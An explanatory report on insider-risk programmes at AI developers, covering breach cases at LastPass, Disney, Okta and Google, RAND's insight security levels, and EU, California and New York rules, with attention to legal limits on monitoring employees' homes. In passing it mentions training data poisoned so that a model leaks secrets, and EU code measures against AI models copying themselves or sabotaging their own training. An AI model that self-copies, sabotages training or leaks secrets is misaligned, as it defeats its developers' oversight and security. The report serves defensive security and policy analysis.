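# Insider-risk programmes at AI developers and the legal limits on monitoring employees' private devices

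## What is an insider-risk programme, and why does it concern employees' homes?

An insider-risk programme is the people, rules and tools an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm that insiders cause or that others cause through them. Governments and large companies have long run such programmes. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now run them too, because their most valuable secrets fit on a disk or, in some cases, can be stated in a sentence. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has installed turnstiles and walled-off "tented spaces" in its offices.

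Turnstiles protect an office, but employees take their phones home, and many work from home for part of the week. An employer that wants to lower the risk in employees' homes soon has to deal with equipment it does not own and people it does not employ.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person, such as an employee or contractor, with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who had such access in the past. This matters for research companies because a researcher who resigns still has the knowledge she gained there.

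Neither version mentions malice, which is a fairly recent change. Until May 2023, NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, defined an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. It dropped that wording because its research indicated that staff also cause harm unintentionally, and because the old definition did not clearly distinguish the few who become a threat from everyone else with access. Some specialists still prefer the narrow sense. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reserves the word for people who betray an organisation's trust through conduct that could harm it, and applies the same test to AI systems.

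The narrow definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it leaves out some risks that arise at home. If a criminal hijacks an engineer's phone, the company's secrets may leak through her account, but she is not an insider under this definition because she has not betrayed anyone. The broad definition counts every employee as an insider, so the term does not imply wrongdoing.

Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, a handbook from Carnegie Mellon University, separate the threat (the potential for someone with access to do harm) from the risk (how likely that harm is, and how bad). They do so because no organisation has the money to prevent every incident, so it must decide which assets to protect first and how much loss it can accept. The handbook lists management, human resources, lawyers, physical security, information technology, information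 security, data owners and software engineers as participants. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026 and, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), recommends a governance group that also includes privacy staff. Lawyers and privacy staff have more to do when a programme extends beyond the office.

### Malice, carelessness and takeover

Harm reaches an organisation through its insiders in three ways.

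A **malicious** insider causes harm intentionally. CISA's examples include people who want revenge for a missed promotion and people who steal designs in the hope of advancing their careers.

A **careless** insider does not intend harm. CISA splits this group into negligent insiders, who know the rules but ignore them (for example, by putting off security updates), and those who make accidental mistakes, such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address.

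A **compromised** insider is someone whose device or account an outsider has taken over. CISA has no separate type for this person and lists clicking a phishing link (a link in a fraudulent message) under accidents. Security firms more often treat takeover as its own category. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust divides incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. Rex Booth of SailPoint adds that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell which of these has happened. Both men have products to sell, but Booth's point holds because a login record contains an account name and a time, and it looks the same whether a thief or the employee logged in.

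The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) gives the most detailed recent count. The institute interviewed 8,750 practitioners at 354 organisations and attributed 53% of insider incidents to negligence, 27% to malice and 20% to stolen credentials. Incidents involving stolen credentials cost the most, at about $842,000 each, against roughly $745,000 for each of the other two types. These figures need some care because DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study, and every organisation in it had already suffered at least one serious insider event. The categories also overlap, because Ponemon counts unpatched devices as negligence even though these are the devices attackers take over.

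Carnegie Mellon's collection of more than 3,000 cases has the opposite gap. Gardner and colleagues include only incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, and an engineer whose account somebody stole is unlikely to end up in court. The shares are therefore rough, but it seems safe to say that deliberate betrayal is a minority of what these programmes deal with.

### How a takeover reaches into the home

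Suppose an attacker wants an engineer's work account. Her employer protects its laptops well, so her own phone is easier to attack. The attacker could text her a link to a fake login page, or use an old flaw in the phone's software to get in without her doing anything. From the phone, the attacker may collect saved passwords, login codes and messages from colleagues, and may use the microphone to listen to calls she takes at home. The attacker then logs in to the company's systems as her, and every record of the session is under her name.

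If someone breaks into the phone of an employee who has done little or nothing wrong, a programme designed to find guilty employees would not address the problem. A phone that was harder to break into would help. This is the main reason to treat home security as part of insider risk.

The research organisation RAND has mapped these routes for AI developers in particular. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, list 44 ways of attack, and a good number of them run through private life:

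- breaking into an employee's home to get at a work device
- listening or watching through a phone, headset or smart television close to where someone is working
- moving from one hacked device to another on the same network
- finding the copies of code and notes that researchers keep on personal devices

They add that home offices may lack the physical security of a corporate building. Their catalogue draws on a literature scan and the judgement of twenty experts, so it covers what could plausibly happen but doesn't measure how often it does. According to Security Today's summary, CISA's revised guide also names home internet connections, documents, company equipment and extra digital storage as risks of remote work.

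Figures on attacks in general point the same way, with a complication. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), click rates for lures on mobile devices were 40% higher than for phishing emails. But stolen credentials are losing ground as a way in. TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) gives their share in Verizon's data as 13% of breaches, against 31% for flaws in software. For a household this changes the advice more than the problem, because phones and routers run software too, and many people are slow to update them. (Verizon's percentages cover breaches of every kind, wherever they began.)

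### Weights stay on servers, insights travel

AI developers have two kinds of secret to protect, and the home matters much more for one than for the other.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model the same day, without doing any research. They are bulky, often hundreds of gigabytes or more, and form a single digital object that a company can lock away. RAND's earlier framework for protecting weights, from 2024, calls for keeping them only on servers and never on laptops, starting at the second of its five levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this rule alone removes whole categories of attack on employees' devices.

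Algorithmic insights are the research methods and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a better model design, a better way to prepare training data, or a cheap technique that makes a finished model more useful. They can be worth more than any single model because a company can apply them to each model it builds afterwards. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use stolen insights, and some insights lose their value within weeks when others find them independently.

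Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others, including some of the most important, fit into a few sentences and are therefore hard to protect. RAND's example of a short one is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call, a chat at a party, a photograph of a screen or a handwritten note. In a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, hired testers tried to capture sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking, and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

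According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described one large code repository where anyone with access to the code could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain its model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict access controls. Even on OpenAI's account, then, most employees could not access the weights but could access a good deal of the company's know-how.

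A developer can do much to protect its model weights by keeping them off every device that leaves the building. But employees take insights home in their heads whatever the rules are, and some of those insights will come up in video calls at home. The more a company worries about protecting its insights, the more it will be tempted to monitor places where it has little right to look.

### Monitoring and hardening

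An employer can monitor or harden a device in an employee's home. Monitoring means collecting information about what a person does, in a form the employer can read or act on. Hardening means making a device, account or network harder to break into, without needing to know what its owner does with it.

Vendors sell both as "security", often in the same product, so the label doesn't reliably distinguish them. Most tools can be told apart by asking what data leaves the device, who can read it, whether anyone can use it against the employee, and whether the employee can refuse without penalty.

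Suppose an employer gives staff security keys for their private accounts and wants to install keystroke loggers on their private computers. A security key is a small device that its owner plugs into a computer or holds against a phone to log in. It works only with the genuine site where its owner registered it, so a fake login page gets nothing an attacker could reuse. A keystroke logger is software that records every key a person presses and sends the record elsewhere.

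| Question | Free security key | Keystroke logger |
|---|---|---|
| What data leaves the device? | A proof of identity, which goes only to the site where the owner logs in | Everything anyone types, passwords and private messages included |
| Who can read it? | That site. The employer does not learn which private accounts the key protects | The employer, perhaps the software vendor, and whoever breaks into either |
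| Can anyone use it against the employee? | Hardly, as it holds no record of what she does | Yes, in a disciplinary case, a dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Can the employee refuse without penalty? | Yes, if it is a real gift | Rarely, since people with something to hide would be the first to decline |

The answers depend on the terms as well as the technology. If the employer keeps a list of people who declined the key and raises their refusal at their next review, the fourth answer changes. If it installs the logger only on a laptop it owns and tells staff so, the logger exposes much less of their private life, though it still counts as monitoring.

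Many tools are harder to classify as either hardening or monitoring. A filter that blocks known malicious websites hardens a home network, but it has to receive the name of every site that anyone in the house tries to visit. Whether that amounts to monitoring depends on who runs the filter and what data they keep.

Hardening helps most with compromised employees and prevents some carelessness, but a security key doesn't stop a malicious insider who is authorised to log in. A keystroke logger might catch her, unless she photographs the screen or tells someone the idea in person. Malice is the main reason for monitoring, but monitoring private computers takes away everyone else's privacy to look for a few people. It can also create a new security risk, because attackers could steal the record of everything employees type at home, including their passwords.

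### Why the home is different in law

To justify inspecting a work laptop, an employer usually starts from the facts that it owns the machine and has told the employee what it records. It does not own the employee's personal phone, family computer or home router, even if it has paid part of the phone bill.

An employee who signs a monitoring policy consents only for herself and cannot waive the privacy of another adult in her home. A partner, child or flatmate may use the same computer, and nearly always uses the same network. A keystroke logger on a shared computer records the flatmate's passwords along with the employee's.

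## How have private devices, accounts and home networks figured in real cases?

Four well-documented breaches since 2022 involved an employee's own device or account. At LastPass and Disney, an outsider broke into an employee's home computer and from there got into work accounts. At Okta and Google, secrets went from a work laptop into an employee's private Google account. The Google employee was the only dishonest one of the four, and Google is the only AI developer in the group. Attackers have used home routers mostly to hide the source of attacks on someone other than the router's owner.

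### Work logins on a home computer

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores a person's passwords in an encrypted "vault" that opens with one master password. In 2022 somebody copied a backup of the company's customer database. The fullest account is in *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, fined the company's British arm £1,228,283.

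LastPass stored the backup's encryption key in locked form, so a thief needed three keys to read the backup: an access key for the cloud storage that held it, the encryption key, and the key that unlocked the encryption key. In August 2022 an attacker got into a software developer's company laptop, used the developer's own session to get past the second login step, and copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code. The copied material included the locked encryption key. LastPass noticed the intrusion on 11 August but believed the encryption key was still safe, because only four senior engineers had the key to unlock it in their work vaults.

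One of those four also opened his work vault on his own desktop computer at home. The computer ran Plex, a program for streaming films and music, in a version with a serious, publicly known flaw. On 12 August an attacker, possibly the same one, used the flaw to install a keystroke logger and recorded his master password. LastPass also required a one-time code at login, but the attacker bypassed this by stealing a cookie, a small file that marked the computer as trusted. The engineer had linked his private and work vaults, as was common at the company, so the master password opened both. The work vault contained the two missing keys. LastPass replaced the storage access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the attacker exported the vault's contents on 20 August, presumably including the new keys.

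By 22 September the attacker had the email addresses of 1,631,410 British customers and encrypted copies of about 1.2 million of their vaults. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the passwords inside. An alert on LastPass's own cloud storage went off on 15 October, but it went to a mailing list of one LastPass employee and staff from a sister company. The LastPass security team heard about it 18 days later.

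LastPass staff could reach the company's internal network only from a company laptop, and phones that received company email had to run management software. But employees could open their web-based vaults from any browser. The ICO concluded that LastPass should have let the engineer open his work vault only on company-managed devices. In its view, this would have cut the risk significantly but not removed it, because the first intrusion came through a company laptop.

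It treated the linked vaults as a second, smaller failing. With separate master passwords, the attacker would have had to stay hidden until the engineer next opened his work vault on that computer. That would have given LastPass more time, perhaps a day or a month.

The home computer and the Plex software belonged to the engineer, while LastPass decided where its vaults could be opened and whether staff could link them. Neither of the ICO's measures would have given the company any information about what he did at home. The engineer could also have closed this particular route by updating Plex, but LastPass would have needed some view of his private machine to check that he had. Plex was only one of the programs on that machine, and a rule about the vault covers all of them.

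LastPass gradually separated work from employees' private devices and accounts. It banned linked vaults in May 2023 and finished giving every employee a company-owned mobile device at the end of 2024, more than two years after the breach. Its policy now forbids employees to work on private devices or use company devices privately unless the company explicitly approves it.

In 2024 a Disney employee, Matthew Van Andel, downloaded a free program for making AI images onto his home computer. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (2025), Ryan Kramer admitted that he had published the program and hidden malware in it. The malware gave him access to the computer and to an online account where Van Andel kept passwords for private and work accounts. Kramer used those passwords to enter Slack, the messaging service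 that Disney's staff used, and downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of channels. At least two other people had installed the same program, and Kramer got into their accounts too.

The Wall Street Journal's *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool* (2025) adds Van Andel's side. It dates the download to February 2024, whereas prosecutors put it in April or May. The online account was a vault at 1Password, another password manager, and he had not turned on a second login step for it. He also used 1Password to generate the one-time codes for many of his other accounts, so anyone who opened the vault could get both the passwords and the codes for those accounts. A second login step on the vault might not have kept the attacker out. A 1Password spokesman told the newspaper that an attacker with a keystroke logger on someone's computer has "nearly unrestricted access", and at LastPass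 a stolen cookie was enough to get round the one-time code.

Van Andel learned of the hack in July, when Kramer, posing as a Russian hacktivist group, sent him a message that mentioned a lunch with colleagues. He called Disney's incident team, which confirmed that someone had broken into his Slack account. The team found nothing suspicious on his work laptop and told him to check his own devices. His antivirus program had missed the malware, but a second one found it almost immediately.

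More monitoring of the work laptop would not have helped, since Kramer did not need to touch it. But Disney did control who could enter its Slack channels and from which machines. If it had admitted only company devices, the stolen login would have been of little use to him. A limit on bulk downloads, or an alert when one account started copying thousands of channels, might have stopped him partway. Disney could have taken these measures using its own systems and records, without looking at the home computer.

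The hack harmed Van Andel's family more than it harmed Disney. Kramer published Van Andel's bank and medical details, strangers took over his children's gaming accounts, and the leaked logins included one for the cameras inside his home. Disney told investors that it did not expect a material effect on its business.

Eleven days after the ordeal began, Disney dismissed Van Andel, saying that a review of his work laptop showed he had viewed pornography on it. He denies this, and Disney says its review firmly refutes his denial. An employer that cannot see its employees' home computers depends on them to report hacks, but whoever is right, a colleague who read this story could reasonably hesitate to do so.

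In May 2026 a federal judge sentenced Kramer to one year and three months in prison, MyNewsLA reported.

### Private accounts on a work laptop

Okta sells login systems to other companies, so a break-in at Okta can give an intruder access to its customers' systems. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files from 134 customers in Okta's support system. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), by the company's chief security officer, explains how. An employee had signed in to Chrome on an Okta laptop with a personal Google profile, and the username and password of a support-system account were saved in the employee's personal Google account. A password saved there is available on any other device where the owner signs in.

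Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely broke into the Google account or one of the employee's private devices. Some of the support files contained session tokens, which let anyone who holds them use a logged-in session without signing in again. The intruder used these tokens to take over the sessions of five customers.

Two customers reported suspicious activity before Okta had noticed any, 1Password on 29 September and BeyondTrust on 2 October. Okta's investigators spent two weeks searching logs of opened support cases, but the intruder was fetching files through a different page, which produced a different kind of log entry. On 16 October they found the account the intruder was using, after BeyondTrust had given them an IP address to search for. Bradbury later wrote in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the intruder had also downloaded a report containing names and email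 addresses.

Okta responded with a browser setting that stops staff from signing in to Chrome with a personal Google profile on an Okta laptop. This is probably the cheapest fix in any of these cases, and it gives Okta no information about anyone's Google account. But it is narrow, because an employee could still type the same password into a phone.

The stolen password belonged to a service account, which is used by software rather than a particular person, and it gave access to view and change customers' support cases. A reusable password with that much access is dangerous wherever it ends up. Okta was explaining its own failure, and an explanation that starts with an employee's Google profile draws attention away from the company's choice to have such a password.

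Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres, deliberately moved confidential files into his private Google Cloud account. According to the first indictment, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began in May 2022 and uploaded more than 500 files over about a year. The same office's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (February 2025) put the number of files at more than 1,000. While he was uploading files, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, without telling Google about either.

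Google logged certain transfers out of its network, including uploads to cloud storage services, and compared where employees logged in with where they used their badges. Ding copied the material into another form on his work laptop before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office entrance in the United States, so that he seemed to be at work.

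On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files, to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had searched all his private devices and accounts and permanently deleted anything that came from his job. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

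Google learned on 29 December that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google already had those records when it accepted his signed statement three weeks earlier, and searching them then would have revealed the larger theft. Blocking uploads from work laptops to private cloud accounts would have prevented theft by this method, although an engineer this determined might have photographed his screen instead.

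Neither measure required access to his private accounts. The FBI got a search warrant to look inside them, even though they were on Google's own service.

The signed statement was the only measure that covered Ding's private life, and it depended on his honesty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence showing that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he had already signed the statement by then. A statement like this may be useful in court, and it probably prompts honest people to find files they had forgotten, but it did not protect Google against Ding.

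In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of espionage because there was too little evidence that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding was appealing as of October, when the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

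xAI, which develops the Grok models, made a similar accusation in 2025, when it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li over files it says he copied to private storage.

### Home routers as cover

States have also taken over large numbers of home devices. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China, had used the routers to hide the origin of its attacks on American infrastructure. Most were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates from their makers.

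A month later the department described a similar operation against hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence was using. Criminals had first broken into these routers because their owners had never changed the default administrator passwords. The largest of these networks, made public in September 2024, had more than 200,000 routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices around the world. The department said that it was controlled by Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company, which the US Treasury sanctioned the following January.

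In all three networks, attackers used the routers mainly to relay attacks on other targets. The official announcements do not describe attackers moving from a router to a resident's work laptop, though RAND's catalogue of attacks includes that kind of movement between devices on one network. The more immediate problem for an AI developer is that an attacker can use a stolen login through an ordinary household connection, perhaps in the employee's own city. Google's comparison of login locations with badge records would then be less likely to raise an alarm.

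In these cases the router and everything passing through it were private, and the owner's employer controlled none of it. Replacing an unsupported router, installing updates and changing the default password would have kept out most of these attackers, and none of these steps requires reading a household's traffic. The Justice Department said that the FBI's operation against Volt Typhoon's network collected no content from the routers. It also warned that a cleaned router could be infected again if its owner restarted it without securing it. An employer has no equivalent of the FBI's warrant, so it can only offer help, which the household may refuse.

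### How often is the home the way in?

There is no public count of how many breaches begin in an employee's home. Attackers used stolen credentials in nearly 40% of financially motivated intrusions in 2024, about twice the share in 2022, according to figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, cited by the Wall Street Journal. Verizon's 13% is not comparable because it covers breaches of all kinds. Neither figure distinguishes between passwords taken from private computers and those taken at work.

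Known cases are also a skewed sample. The Disney theft became public because Kramer published what he took. Okta's customers complained until the company found the cause, and LastPass had to report to a regulator because it had lost customers' personal data. A company that loses a training method to a competitor may never find out, and if it does, it may have no customers to notify and good reason to keep quiet.

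Even a thorough investigation can fail to find how an attacker got in. LastPass never learned how the attacker gained access to the first engineer's company laptop, partly because a routine system upgrade coincided with the intrusion. Private devices, accounts and home networks could therefore matter more than these cases suggest, but they could also matter less if companies find it easier to blame an employee's private account than their own systems.

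All four companies could eventually trace the thefts because their own systems had recorded someone logging in or moving files. But algorithmic insights can be stolen without doing either. If someone listens to a video call through a hacked phone, the employer's logs show only an ordinary meeting.

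## What do security frameworks and AI laws ask developers to do?

RAND has published the most detailed public guidance on protecting AI secrets from insiders, but it is voluntary. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, but these laws and the EU's accompanying code deal with insiders in only a few lines, mostly about model weights. None of them gives employers a new right to look into an employee's home.

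### How RAND built its levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) divides attackers into five groups by skill and budget, and describes a level of security that should stop each one. The weakest attacker is a single person with some security experience, a few days and up to $1,000. The third group includes criminal gangs with ten professionals and up to $1 million, as well as insiders, who have far less money and skill but already have access. The strongest attacker is a leading state that puts 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation over several years.

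The team interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. It focused on model weights, partly because they are easier to defend than a model's design, which more people need to know. It therefore left out design secrets, which are the most likely to reach an employee's home.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed those secrets in July 2026. They kept the five groups of attackers and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it, plus the matching measures for weights. A company can choose different levels for its two kinds of secret, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

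Of the 44 ways of attack in the new report, 38 come from the earlier one. Five of the six new ones depend on what people say, show or remember:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting a camera or microphone inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in friendly conversation
- learning them from someone who has left the company

In the sixth, an attacker tampers with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

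RAND set the levels with help from the same twenty experts who worked on the catalogue of attacks. Ten of them attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts rated how feasible each attack was and how well defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict. They also held eight 45-minute interviews.

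These ratings don't measure how many thefts a company would avoid by moving from ISL2 to ISL3. The attackers' budgets are also based on people doing most of the hacking. A small group that can hand the work to AI may be able to do much more than its budget would otherwise allow.

### What the levels mean for private life

ISL1 mostly adds basic protection for company systems. From ISL2 onwards, several measures affect employees' own devices or their lives outside work. The table sorts them into hardening, monitoring and restrictions. Restrictions limit what employees may do but do not necessarily collect information about them. RAND does not sort its measures this way, and some could go in more than one column.

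| Level | Hardening | Monitoring | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Mobile device management (MDM), protective DNS, security training | Depends on how the employer sets up MDM and protective DNS | No sensitive insights in texts, private email or unmanaged messaging apps |
| ISL3 | Locked-down email apps on phones | Behaviour analytics, spot checks, screening of new hires | No private devices for AI research |
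| ISL4 | Phones in a hardened mode, if staff use them for work on insights | Surveillance of travel and communications, reporting of relationships, searches on leaving secure areas | Remote work only from approved fixed locations, prior approval for travel |
| ISL5 | Work only in isolated, physically protected facilities | Government clearance or similar vetting | No remote work on insights, tighter travel limits, possibly housing on site |

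Mobile device management (MDM) software lets an employer set rules on a phone or computer and lock or erase it. At ISL2, it covers every phone, laptop and tablet that can open systems containing insights. An engineer who reads research documents on her own phone would therefore have to let her employer manage that phone. Protective DNS, which blocks lookups of known malicious sites, covers any internet-connected device that stores or can access insights.

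Under ISL2, developers should also ask departing employees to confirm that they have returned or deleted company data in their personal accounts. Linwei Ding gave Google a similar assurance while he still had the stolen files.

ISL3 bars private devices from AI research, even where a secure remote connection would be technically possible. This removes the main reason for managing an employee's own phone. ISL3 also increases monitoring, but much of it takes place on company systems. Behaviour analytics software, for example, learns how each person normally uses those systems and flags departures from that pattern.

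Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe spot checks as random checks of workspaces, device use and the handling of sensitive material. They do not specify whether a desk at home counts as a workspace. If it does, a security officer might ask to enter the home of an employee who works there two days a week.

At ISL4, monitoring extends to employees' lives through a surveillance programme that combines records of building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of communications. Employees with access to the most sensitive insights must also report any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. RAND does not limit "communications" to work accounts. Reading messages on a company's own chat system is very different from reading employees' private messages, so a company adopting this measure would have to decide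 where to draw the line.

ISL4 is the first level to rule out working on insights at home. Its rule on remote work is called "Approved fixed locations", but the detailed description allows only approved office locations. ISL5 allows this work only on secured company premises. It also forbids employees to discuss insights in personal conversations outside approved areas, a rule that nobody could fully enforce without listening to those conversations.

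RAND recommends keeping private devices away from the work, and most of the monitoring it adds is of people. None of the measures it adds for insights covers a device that an employee never uses for work. RAND does not recommend giving employees a safer router or help with the family computer at any level, although its list of attacks includes listening through a nearby phone or smart television. This gap matters most at ISL2 and ISL3, where employees may still work on insights at home.

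### Limiting what an employee can take home

The measure Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasise most is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the parts of the research she needs. In their main example, a researcher wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. At a company without compartmentalisation, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop.

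At ISL2 the head of the other team sends her a summary because she does not need the recipe itself. At ISL3 the company has formal, code-named compartments, and a colleague prepares a summary that omits the recipe's techniques. The company logs the transfer, and its monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged material before.

Someone who broke into her laptop at home would then find the summary but not the recipe. The company has limited the damage from a break-in without learning anything about her home. It does collect more information about what she requests at work, but it can do that on its own systems. Compartmentalisation protects less against the people who wrote the recipe, because they know all of it.

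### What the experts disputed, and what they left out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes the security a company would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker. The company must decide which insights deserve that protection.

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, which RAND expects to add little burden. ISL3 brings noticeable limits, though RAND compares it to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the higher levels justified the costs to productivity, collaboration and company culture, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive. They also disagreed about costly physical protection such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Experts from intelligence mostly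 thought it essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money.

RAND says little about employment law. It chose to focus on companies' internal measures rather than outside regulation, and its list of participants' expertise includes hardware, supply chains and human spying, but not law, human resources or privacy. The measure closest to an employee protection, at ISL2, lets staff report security concerns without fear of reprisal.

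Some of the measures raise legal questions. A duty to report relationships could force an employee to reveal whom she is dating without that person's consent. At ISL5, RAND suggests limiting some insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign-national staff. For a private employer, restricting researchers' access by nationality could conflict with discrimination law, but RAND mentions only that the company might need to coordinate with government vetting. The levels are a useful list of measures that might stop an attacker, but a company still has to find out which of them it may lawfully use.

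### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice, sets out one way to meet those duties. The independent experts who led work on the chapter assumed it would concern only about five to 15 companies.

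A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act without following the Code of Practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

A company that signs the code must state which attackers it intends to stop, and insiders must be among them. The code then lists specific measures. Those most relevant to employees are:

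- background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights, or might reasonably get it
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- periodic "personnel integrity testing"
- limits on how many people have direct access to unreleased weights
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- tools that detect attacks on "all networks and devices", with a security team to respond to alerts

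The code's "Insider threats" section contains only four measures, two of which deal with AI models that might copy themselves or sabotage their own training. A signatory may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the change in a report to the EU's AI Office. In the same report, it must explain how far its security matches recognised guidance, and the code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance.

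Two of the measures could affect employees' private lives, depending on how a company reads them. The code's security appendix does not define integrity testing, which might mean a staged bribe or a request for files that the employee should refuse. The phrase "all networks and devices" could include devices that employees own. Endpoint detection, one of the tools the appendix mentions, records activity on a machine and flags signs of an attack. On an employee's own phone, it could show her employer a good deal about how she uses it. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep private phones off the company's systems.

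The code's security duties cover models and the infrastructure that holds them. The code has detailed rules for "model parameters", meaning weights, but none specifically for algorithmic insights. Its rules on insiders probably would not cover a leak in which a neighbour overheard a training method during a video call.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties", according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The duty therefore covers threats from insiders. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists the same duty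 and others, such as explaining how the company uses outside parties to assess its risks.

Companies covered by this duty have annual revenue above $500 million and use very large amounts of computing power. They must update the framework at least once a year. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose, but they have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company could protect its weights with strict technical limits and either little or extensive monitoring, and describe either approach in its framework. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) lists greater transparency as one of its aims, which fits this focus on disclosure.

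Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their cybersecurity practices and details of their internal governance, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

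Amendments to the New York law give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, so detailed requirements on insiders are more likely to come from there than from the text of the law.

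President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not require developers to address insider threats. It also cannot repeal state laws by itself, so developers still have to prepare for both states' requirements.

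### Do these rules permit more monitoring?

The European code comes closest to requiring surveillance of staff, but it does not override privacy law. Its introduction states that other EU laws complement it, and those include data-protection law. A company therefore still needs a legal basis to monitor employees. It would also struggle to argue that the code required the monitoring, since signing is optional and signatories may replace the listed measures.

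California's law requires developers to describe their security, but describing a form of monitoring does not make it lawful. Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, so one that announced checks on employees' private phones could commit itself to something that privacy law forbids. This may give companies a reason to promise less. New York's duty to publish works in much the same way, and a state regulator could not use its rulemaking power to override federal limits on reading private communications.

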